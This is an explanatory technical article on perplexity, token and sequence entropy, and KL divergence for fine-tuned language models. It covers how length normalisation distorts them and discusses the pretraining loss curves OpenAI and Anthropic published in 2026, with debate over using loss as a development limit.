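# Perplexity, entropy and KL divergence as measures of fine-tuned language models, and how response length distorts them

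## The three measures and how each is computed for one response

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, only to predict it, and call the result a base model. They then fine-tune the model to work as an assistant, write code or solve mathematics problems, by training it on example answers or rewarding it for outputs that people or automatic checks approve of. Fine-tuning shifts the model's probabilities, so finding out what it did requires measuring that shift.

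Researchers do most of that measuring with three numbers. Perplexity measures how predictable a given text is under a model. Entropy measures how much a model's own outputs vary. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, which is frozen and is usually the model that fine-tuning started from. Researchers compute all three from the probabilities of single tokens and usually divide them by the length of the text.

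Fine-tuning also changes response length. A model that has learned to reason before answering produces much longer responses than it did before. A per-token figure can therefore fall because the total fell or because the number of tokens grew, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell which.

### The probability of a response

A response is one complete output to one prompt. It includes the end-of-response token, a marker that the model generates like any other token and at which generation stops. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the response, so that $y_T$ is the end marker and $T$ counts it. The model gives the first token a probability in the light of the prompt, the next token a probability in the light of the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end. The probability of the response is the product:

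$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, make this the formal starting point: a language model is a probability distribution over all finite strings, and it factors into next-token probabilities with the end marker as the last factor. The marker's own probability has a plain meaning, which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) spells out. Given that a response begins with the text so far, it is the chance that the response is exactly that text and nothing more.

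*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) notes in a footnote that some authors leave the end marker out of their definitions, and a toy case shows the problem this causes. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. Response A is an empty reply, so its only token is the end marker. Response B is 100 tokens long, with 99 tokens of text and then the marker. Only the first token is uncertain, because every later token in B has probability 1. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the fine-tuned model gives A 0.1 and B 0.9. If the calculation leaves out the end marker, A has no tokens, so its probability is an empty product, which is 1. B still has 0.5. The two values under the reference model then add up to 1.5, so they don't form a probability distribution, and measures computed from them will mean little.

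Even with an end marker in its vocabulary, a model can assign finite texts a total probability of less than 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) describes a model over two symbols, *a* and *b*, whose next-token probabilities sum to 1 at every step. After a *b*, only another *b* can follow, so a text that reaches *b* never ends, and part of the total probability goes to infinite strings. Practical systems create a milder version of this problem by stopping generation at a length limit. A response that reaches the limit has no end marker, so the product of its token probabilities is the probability that a response begins with that text, not the probability of a complete response.

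### Surprisal and perplexity

A product of several hundred probabilities is an unreadably small number, so everyone works with logarithms. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

$$s_t = -\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Surprisal is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 has 0.693, and one with probability 0.1 has 2.303. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisal of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

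Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right)$$

Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, part of the documentation for the most common language-model software library, uses this definition. A text with perplexity 20 is as hard to predict, on average, as a sequence in which each token is picked uniformly at random from 20 options.

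The formula for perplexity is always the same, but what it measures depends almost entirely on where the text came from. If a person wrote the text and the model has never seen it, perplexity measures how well the model predicts human writing. If the fine-tuned model generated the text and the reference model scores it, perplexity measures how predictable the fine-tuned model's output is under the reference model. Papers on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes instead of producing it left to right, rely heavily on this second kind of score, which they call "generative perplexity". *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for such models, reminds readers that generative perplexity is not the generating model's perplexity on held-out text.

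The context also matters. Hugging Face scored one dataset, WikiText-2, with one model, GPT-2 large. When the program cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so that the start of each block had almost no context, perplexity came out at 19.44. With overlapping blocks that supplied at least 512 tokens of context wherever the text had them, it came out at 16.44. For a response to a prompt, then, the scoring model needs the prompt in front of it, even though the prompt's own tokens do not count towards the score. (The way a model cuts text into tokens changes perplexity as well.)

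A and B each have probability 0.5 under the reference, so each has a total surprisal of 0.693 nats. A is one token long, so its perplexity is 2. B is a hundred tokens long, so its perplexity is $\exp(0.00693)$, or 1.007. Perplexity makes A look like a coin toss and B look nearly certain, even though the reference is equally likely to produce either.

### Token entropy and sequence entropy

Surprisal belongs to a token that has occurred. Entropy is the surprisal to expect before anything occurs. At one position it is

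$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with the sum running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. This is token entropy. It needs the model's full list of next-token probabilities, but one pass over a finished response supplies that list for every position at once. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) computes it in this way as a warning sign of false answers, then averages over the positions, on the ground that longer answers accumulate more entropy.

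Sequence entropy asks the same thing of whole responses:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \ln p(y \mid x)$$

Sequence entropy uses the same model to generate and score responses. It measures how widely the model's responses to the prompt vary, and its exponential is a kind of effective number of responses. In the toy case, the reference has a sequence entropy of 0.693, or 2 effective responses, and the fine-tuned model has 0.325, or about 1.4. Token entropies add up to sequence entropy if they are summed along responses the model itself generated and then averaged over those responses. The fine-tuned model's token entropy in the toy case is 0.325 at the first position and zero at the other 99.

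Part of sequence entropy is uncertainty about length. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) writes the entropy of a sequence as the entropy of its length plus the entropy that remains once the length is known, which holds because a response determines its own length. For A and B, the length also determines the response, so all 0.325 nats are uncertainty about whether the reply will be empty or long. In a real model, some entropy remains once the length is known, but a fine-tuned model that always stopped at about the same point would still lose sequence entropy, even if its wording at a given length stayed just as varied.

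"Entropy" often also refers to a different quantity, the entropy of the token frequencies within a single text. This "unigram entropy" measures how varied the text's vocabulary is. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show that it has little to do with variety between texts. They wrote an untrained generator that cycles through the 400 most frequent tokens of a web corpus in a fixed order. It emits the same gibberish every time, so its sequence entropy is zero. Yet its unigram entropy was 5.93, compared with 5.48 for the human-written text, and its generative perplexity was 19.6, compared with 17.1. *Open CDLM* proves a more general result. For any distribution over a finite collection of texts of the same length, some distribution over at most three of those texts has exactly the same average surprisal and the same average unigram entropy. More samples would not help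 these measures distinguish the two distributions, because they only make the estimates of the same two averages more precise.

### KL divergence in its two directions

Perplexity and entropy each need one scoring model. KL divergence needs two. Write $p$ for the fine-tuned model and $q$ for the reference. The log-ratio of a response is $\ln p(y \mid x) - \ln q(y \mid x)$, positive if fine-tuning made the response more likely and negative if it made it less so. KL divergence is the expected log-ratio when the fine-tuned model generates the responses:

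$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Response A has a log-ratio of $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.609$ and response B has one of $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588$. Their average, weighted by 0.1 and 0.9, is 0.368 nats. A single log-ratio can be negative, as A's is, but the expectation over whole responses never is. Lambert explains why in *Q&A 2*, a lecture that accompanies an online textbook on fine-tuning with human feedback. KL divergence is the average extra code length when $p$'s output is encoded with a code built for $q$, and no code is shorter on average than one built for $p$.

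The lecture also retracts the word "distance", because swapping the models changes the result. The version above is the reverse KL, and "KL divergence" without qualification means this one. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, averages $\ln q - \ln p$ over responses that the reference generates, and for A and B it is 0.511. Suppose fine-tuning had removed response A. The reverse KL would rise to only 0.693, because the fine-tuned model would always produce B, which the reference produces half the time. The forward KL would be infinite, because half of the reference's responses would be impossible under the fine-tuned model. Reverse KL is therefore sensitive to new behaviour that was rare before fine-tuning, and forward KL is sensitive to old behaviour that fine-tuning removed.

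| Measure | Generates the text | Scores the text | What it measures | Toy case (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of human text | a person | any one model | how well the model predicts human writing | – |
| Perplexity of fine-tuned output | fine-tuned model | reference | how ordinary the output is under the reference | expected surprisal 0.693 |
| Token entropy | any source of context | the model under study | how open the next token is | 0.325 at the first token, then 0 |
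| Sequence entropy | fine-tuned model | fine-tuned model | how much whole responses vary | 0.325 |
| Reverse KL | fine-tuned model | both | how unusual the new behaviour is for the reference | 0.368 |
| Forward KL | reference | both | how much old behaviour the new model has lost | 0.511 |

Nobody can evaluate these sums exactly for a real model. As Amini and colleagues point out, the number of possible responses is infinite. Researchers sample some responses and average, then average again over a set of prompts. What makes the job manageable is the chain rule, which breaks the KL divergence of whole responses into KL divergences of single tokens:

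$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Zucchet and Linderman (2026) give the full proof in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The expectation of this sum over responses from $p$ is the sum of the expected log-ratios at each position. The term for position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$, so later tokens don't affect its expectation. Given the prefix, the expected log-ratio of the next token is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Tang and Munos (2025) state the same rule in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and make explicit that $T$ is random. The sum has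 one term per token, so the number of terms varies with the length of the response the model generates.

Zucchet and Linderman note that the prefixes come from the first model in the formula. A reverse KL of whole responses therefore requires text from the fine-tuned model, and a forward KL requires text from the reference. Some training methods compute forward token-level divergences along the fine-tuned model's responses, but their sum is not a forward KL divergence.

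### From a prompt to a number

The computation takes few lines of code. *Regularization*, Lambert's chapter in the same textbook, includes code for KL divergence. The same steps also compute the other measures once masking is added.

1. Sample a response to the prompt from the fine-tuned model, and keep the end marker.
2. Run both models once over the prompt and response together. No sampling happens here. Each model returns, for every position, its probabilities for the next token over the whole vocabulary.
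3. Mask the prompt, so that its tokens serve as context and drop out of every sum and every count. Mask the padding too, the filler that brings the responses in a batch to equal length.
4. Collect the log-probability that each model gave to each token of the response. For token entropy, or for exact token-level KL, keep the full distribution at each position.
5. Sum over the response, or average.

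Lambert's snippet leaves out the masking, so if the generated sequence includes the prompt, as it does in common libraries, the sum also includes the log-ratios of the prompt tokens, which neither model wrote. Hugging Face's code marks such tokens with the label −100, which the loss function skips. The same code also has to correct its token count for text without a prompt. Each token is predicted at the position before it, so the first token of such a text has no prediction. With a prompt, the last prompt token supplies the prediction for the first response token, and all $T$ response tokens have a score.

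The snippet computes KL divergence in both ways that step 4 allows, once from the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens and once from the full distributions. A single sampled token gives an estimate of the KL divergence at its position that is correct on average but noisy. There is more than one way to compute such an estimate.

Steps 1 to 4 are the same for perplexity, a log-ratio and a KL divergence. For response B, they give 100 log-ratios, of which the first is 0.588 and the rest are zero.

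All of this assumes that the probabilities in step 4 are the ones used to sample the tokens in step 1, but often they are not. Most systems sample at some temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when it is below 1 and flattens it when it is above 1. By default, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, returns log-probabilities from the raw output, before it applies the temperature. According to its guide, these do not reflect the probabilities used in sampling. A separate setting returns the temperature-adjusted log-probabilities.

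In the toy case, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the fine-tuned model's chance of producing A from 0.1 to 0.012. If the resulting responses are scored at temperature 1, the average log-ratio is 0.561. The KL divergence is 0.368 for the fine-tuned model at temperature 1 and 0.627 for the sharpened distribution that produced the responses. The 0.561 matches neither because it averages the first distribution's log-ratios over samples from the second.

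Top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability, causes the same mismatch, as *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) notes for responses drawn from a reference model. It can also make the KL divergence infinite. With a threshold of 0.9, the fine-tuned model in the toy case never produces A, so the forward KL from the reference to the truncated distribution has no finite value. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives this as one reason for avoiding KL divergence on truncated distributions. Even at temperature 1 without truncation, a small mismatch can remain, because two programs can assign different probabilities to the same tokens with identical model weights. Li lists pairs of such programs in *Rollout Correction*, part of the documentation of the training library verl. The safe practice is to recompute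 both models' log-probabilities for the sampled text in the same scoring program.

### The identity that joins them

On the fine-tuned model's own responses, the three measures are tied together by simple arithmetic. For any response,

$$-\ln q(y \mid x) = -\ln p(y \mid x) + \ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

since the two terms in $p$ cancel. Average both sides over responses from $p$. The left side becomes the expected surprisal under the reference. The first term on the right is sequence entropy and the other is KL divergence:

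$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\ln q(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

For A and B, 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368.

Franca and Tong use this to explain why perplexity works well on human text and badly on generated text. When people write the text, the same decomposition makes expected surprisal equal to the entropy of human writing plus the KL divergence from human writing to the model. The entropy of human writing is the same for every model tested, so differences in surprisal are differences in KL divergence, and lower is better. When a model generates the text, the entropy term is that model's own and varies between models. A fall in surprisal under the reference can then mean that the model came closer to the reference or that its outputs became less varied. A generator that always emits the reference's single most probable text gets the lowest possible score, lower than the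 reference itself gets.

In the toy case, the reference's own responses had an expected surprisal of 0.693 before fine-tuning, all of it entropy. Fine-tuning lowered the entropy by 0.368 and raised the KL divergence by the same amount, so their sum stayed at 0.693. An analyst who tracked only the surprisal of the outputs under the reference would have reported no change.

Such trade-offs have changed the results of real comparisons. In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) compared three diffusion language models at several sampling temperatures. Small temperature changes reversed the models' ranking by generative perplexity, although none of the settings looked degenerate by unigram entropy. They recommend running each model over a range of temperatures and comparing perplexities at equal entropy. This advice follows from the identity, but it uses unigram entropy as a proxy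 for sequence entropy, and Franca and Tong's gibberish generator shows that this proxy can fail badly.

To get perplexity from the identity, we have to divide by length. *ConvergeFlow* (2026) writes the logarithm of generative perplexity as KL divergence plus entropy, both divided by the number of tokens, $L$. This is correct if every text has the same length, as is usual in tests of diffusion models, but responses to prompts vary in length, so they have no single $L$.

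### Three ways to average

Suppose there are $N$ responses. Response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, and $S_i$ is the sum of a token-level quantity (surprisal, entropy or KL divergence) over those tokens. Researchers use three summaries.

$$\text{response total} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i \qquad \text{per-response average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{S_i}{T_i} \qquad \text{pooled average} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

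The response total is the sum of a response's token values. The per-response average divides each response's total by its token count, then averages the results across responses. Every response therefore counts equally, and a token in a short response weighs more than a token in a long one. The pooled average divides the sum over all responses by the total number of tokens, so every token counts equally and long responses get most of the weight. Length normalisation means dividing by token count in either of these ways.

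The case for dividing by response length is practical. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) notes that a summed KL penalty grows with the length of the response and can push a model towards short outputs. The theoretical case is weaker. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls length normalisation an ad hoc solution and a heuristic, and credits Malinin and Gales with making it popular in 2020. In software, one word in a configuration file can determine the choice. For example, verl's filter for unusual responses can use the same token log-ratios individually, summed over the response or averaged over it. Papers often don't state their choice any more explicitly, but Zucchet and Linderman give the formula for their "average entropy", which is a per-response average.

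For A and B, the token-level KL divergence is 0.368 at the first position and zero everywhere else, so the total for each response is 0.368. The per-response average is 0.368 for A and 0.00368 for B, or 0.040 when weighted by how often the fine-tuned model produces each. The pooled average divides 0.368 by the expected length of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1 tokens, which gives 0.0041. For the same two models and prompt, the total is therefore about ninety times the pooled average.

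| Nats | Response total | Per-response average | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the reference | 0.693 | 0.350 | 0.0137 |
| Entropy of the fine-tuned model | 0.325 | 0.035 | 0.0036 |
| Surprisal of fine-tuned responses under the reference | 0.693 | 0.076 | 0.0077 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0.368 | 0.040 | 0.0041 |

The columns differ by more than a change of units, because fine-tuning changed the mix of lengths and so changed the factor between them. Fine-tuning cut entropy roughly in half by the response total, to about a quarter by the pooled average, and to a tenth by the per-response average. The discrepancy is worse for surprisal under the reference. Before fine-tuning, this surprisal equalled the reference's entropy, shown in the top row. After fine-tuning, the response total is still 0.693, but the per-response average has fallen from 0.350 to 0.076. The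 average fell because the long response now turns up more often, while each response is exactly as probable under the reference as before. Anyone with only the per-response figure would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had made the outputs far more predictable to the reference.

The identity holds in every column, apart from rounding, because it holds at each position and so under any weighting of positions. But this requires the full distribution at each position. If we use only the log-ratios of the sampled tokens, the per-response average is badly wrong. A's log-ratio is −1.609 over one token, and B's is 0.588 over a hundred, or 0.0059 per token. Their weighted average is −0.156, although a KL divergence cannot be negative. A larger sample will not fix this, since −0.156 is the expected value. The first token determines the response's length, so dividing by length leaves the negative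 log-ratio at full weight and shrinks the positive one a hundredfold. With enough responses, sampled log-ratios do give the correct response total and pooled average. A published "mean KL per token" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both how it was averaged and whether it was summed over the vocabulary.

Real responses are less lopsided than A and B, though perhaps by less than one might expect. *Sparse but Critical* compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For each trained version, the team ran both it and the base model over that version's solutions to competition mathematics problems. They measured the gap at each position with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL. More than 83% of positions showed almost no difference for one version, and more than 98%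 for the other. The average gap was largest near the start of a response and rose slightly near the end, where differences can affect formatting and stopping, but individual responses also had large gaps in the middle. A longer response of this kind mostly adds positions where the models agree, which lowers both averages and barely changes the total. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example solutions, the same base model differed from the original at many more positions, spread throughout the response. A and B are therefore a fair simplification of reinforcement learning but a poorer one of supervised fine-tuning.

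## Perplexity on a fixed text: the loss figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Fine-tuning cannot change the length of a fixed text. If several models score the same text and split it into the same tokens, each model's total loss is divided by the same number, so average loss ranks the models exactly as total loss would. Response length therefore seems not to distort perplexity on a fixed text. Developers have long used this measure to follow the training of base models, but they rarely publish the results for their best ones. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published such results within two weeks, because OpenAI had proposed using the measure to slow AI development.

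### The two curves

OpenAI published its figures first, on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of text. (They are equivalent because an ideal code stores each token in a number of bits equal to its surprisal.) Pachocki wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common yardstick, and released OpenAI's own record as a first step.

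That record covers 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, describes the text as a fixed set taken from OpenAI's own codebase and held out of training. The chart shows log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains is the average surprisal per token in nats. Developers also call it pretraining loss because pretraining minimises it. OpenAI had tested models on its private code before. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, the GPT-4.5 team preferred this to public benchmarks because models trained on the internet have often already seen the benchmark questions.

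GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 on the chart, and GPT-4 about 0.91. For later models, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released. The perplexity is 2.69 for GPT-3.5 and 2.08 for the unreleased model, so predicting a token of OpenAI's code went from about as hard as choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens to about as hard as choosing between two.

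Most of the fall is recent. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the data and found a fall of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that in the earlier period GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, although GPT-5.2 was far more useful.

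Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which ones. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. The post proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A lower perplexity means a stronger model, so a perplexity limit would set a minimum loss.

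Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but objects to basing a limit on loss. In 机器之心's list, Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, Claude 3 Opus has 0.295, and Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have 0.279. The curve steepens in 2026, as OpenAI's does, with loss falling from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, and 0.225 for an internal model from November.

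Anthropic's published losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't show whose models predict better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measured loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Percentage changes don't depend on the unit. Anthropic's loss fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the companies measured these losses on different code, and one company's code may leave more room for improvement than the other's.

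### The tokenizer sets the denominator

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and developers build their own. One tokenizer may keep a common word or a run of spaces as one token where another splits it into three. The number of tokens in a fixed text therefore depends on both the tokenizer and the text, and log-perplexity divides by that number.

Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 nats on the same 1,000 bytes of text, so they predict it equally well. The first model's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.8 and a perplexity of 2.23. The second model's tokenizer splits it into 320 tokens, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.625 and a perplexity of 1.87. A limit that blocks models with a log-perplexity below 0.70 would block the second model but not the first.

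The cure is to divide by something that no tokenizer can change, such as the number of bytes. Researchers usually also convert nats to bits, by dividing by $\ln 2$:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total surprisal in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

Both models then score 0.289. (A small error remains. A model could generate the same text through other sequences of tokens, and the usual calculation counts only the one its tokenizer produces. The total surprisal is therefore slightly too high, by an amount that differs between models.)

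David Manheim raised this objection on the day of Pachocki's post. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), he notes that Anthropic's tokenizer makes many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI's Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam replied that the company had made no specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that the adjustment is easy, since it needs only a token count and a byte count. Manheim still objected that a company offering a common rule in good faith should not leave competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

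The same problem may also affect comparisons within OpenAI's curve. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the chart does not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which roughly doubled the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which raises the surprisal of each. If the new tokenizer cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 per old token, and its improvement over GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. The lower token count could therefore explain part of the long standstill after GPT-4.

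Different units might also explain much of the gap between the two companies' figures. If a token of code covers three or four bytes, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 nats per token is 0.19 to 0.25 nats per byte, a range that includes Fable 5.2's 0.237. That Anthropic reports loss per byte is only a guess, but the raw figures mean little unless their units are known.

Converting to bits per byte doesn't make losses comparable if the texts differ. Perplexity on one kind of writing may not carry over to another, so *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark that measures it across many domains. The philosopher Toby Ord has a similar concern about OpenAI's chart. He argues that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may favour them. He also suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little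 held-out text.

Some evidence on the code question comes from models with public weights. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, scored base models on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data. Perplexities on the three mixtures were strongly correlated and led to nearly the same conclusions, though individual datasets sometimes agreed less well. Rival companies could also use such new text as a common test without sharing their private code.

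### How much context each token gets

Besides the tokenizer, another hidden setting is how the text is fed to the model. A codebase or a book is usually longer than the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, so the person running the test has to decide how to feed the text through.

One way to score a long text with little compute is to split it into blocks the size of the context window and score each block separately. If a name appears at the end of one block and again in the next, the model has to predict it without access to the earlier mention. The early tokens of each block have little context, so they get high surprisals, which raise the average.

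A sliding window avoids most of this. With a window of 1,024 tokens and a step of 512, each pass after the first scores only the last 512 tokens and uses the first 512 as context. Every token is scored once, and after the opening of the text each has between 512 and 1,023 tokens before it. This requires about twice as many passes. A step of one token would give every token the fullest possible context, but would require a separate pass for each.

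In the Hugging Face test, the sliding window lowered GPT-2 large's perplexity from 19.44 to 16.44 with no change to the model or the text. On the logarithmic scale of the companies' charts, the loss fell from 2.97 to 2.80, or about 0.17 nats per token. At OpenAI's accelerated rate of progress, the loss falls by 0.156 in a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-2's loss on encyclopaedia text was much higher than recent models' loss on code, and the sliding window lowered it by less than 6%. Still, comparing two published perplexities requires knowing the window and step used for each.

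Context windows have also grown enormously since GPT-3.5. If a tester gave each model its full window, the results would reflect both how well the model has learned to predict code and how much surrounding code fits in its window. The extra context could improve predictions considerably in a large codebase, where a file may call functions defined in dozens of others. Using the same window size for all models would isolate how well each has learned to predict code, but it would hide a real advantage of the newer models.

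### Fine-tuning leaves no trace in a base model's loss

OpenAI and Anthropic measure the loss of their models before fine-tuning. Kaplan says that loss, by definition, does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as an assistant. A developer can therefore fine-tune one base model into several very different products and report the same loss for all of them.

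Kaplan compares loss with a capability score to show how much loss misses. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic has an internal version of it. The figures in the table come from 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
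| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The losses are comparable only within each company. The same is nearly true of the scores, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, but its loss is only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse. A limit that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

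The o1 and o3 models had gained the ability to reason at length before answering, but they can't use it when they are scored on a fixed text. The scoring program records the probability a model assigns to each token in an existing file, without letting the model reason first. A model that can find the right line of code only after two pages of reasoning gets no credit for that ability.

Over longer periods, lower loss does go with higher capability. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have much lower losses than their predecessors and much higher scores. According to Faisal, Kaplan's summary is that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. This seems to fit the table, where a strong base model reliably has some capability and fine-tuning adds an amount that can't be predicted from the loss.

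Ivanov estimated how much reasoning models improved beyond what better base models explain. The analysis covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's Epoch score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity (adjusted for the tokenizer). The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that improvement remained after accounting for better base models.

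If this carried over to the leading companies, a cap on base-model perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once a cap had pushed all the effort into other methods. Kaplan's examples suggest that the share of progress made without lowering loss can be larger. The three Sonnets gained 10.5 points in eight months at constant loss, which is faster than Ivanov's open-weight frontier rose from all improvements combined. But Ivanov included only reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the jump from introducing reasoning, while Kaplan's examples include models from before and after it.

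### Scoring the chat model instead of its base

A tester can run the fine-tuned model over the same text. Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so the token count is the same for both models, and any difference in log-perplexity reflects a difference in the probability they assign to the text.

Fine-tuning usually raises perplexity on ordinary text, because the base model was trained to minimise surprisal on such text and fine-tuning optimises a different objective. The toy case with responses A and B shows this if the reference model's own outputs stand in for ordinary text. The reference model's expected surprisal on them is 0.693 nats, while that of the fine-tuned model, which has become less likely to produce A, is 1.204. The increase of 0.511 nats is exactly the forward KL divergence, which measures how much of the old behaviour fine-tuning removed. The match is not exact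 for real human text, because the base model is an imperfect model of human writing, but the increase still reflects probability that fine-tuning took away from such writing.

A model fine-tuned on a lot of code may predict code better than its base did, even as its perplexity on novels rises. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers around each turn, so a text without those markers is an unusual input. Some of the increase in perplexity may come from the opening of the text, before the context makes clear that it is not a conversation.

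Higher perplexity also doesn't necessarily mean less accurate predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković et al., 2026) shows that perplexity can be lower for the less accurate of two models, because an increase in confidence needs a matching increase in accuracy to lower perplexity. In a hypothetical text with two possible tokens at each position, a base model always gives its top choice a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so its average surprisal is 0.50 nats. The fine-tuned model gives its top choice 0.99 and is right 85% of the time. It is more accurate, but its average surprisal is 0.70 nats because each mistake adds 4.6 nats instead of 1.6.

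A chat model's perplexity on ordinary text is a reasonable check for damage from fine-tuning, particularly for comparing several fine-tuned versions of one base model, but it is a poor guide to how good an assistant the model has become. Perplexity computed on the model's own answers raises other problems, because the model also determines their length.

### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki's case for perplexity still has strengths. In 机器之心's summary, perplexity condenses broad ability into one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and can serve as a warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, during which some of the dangers may appear.

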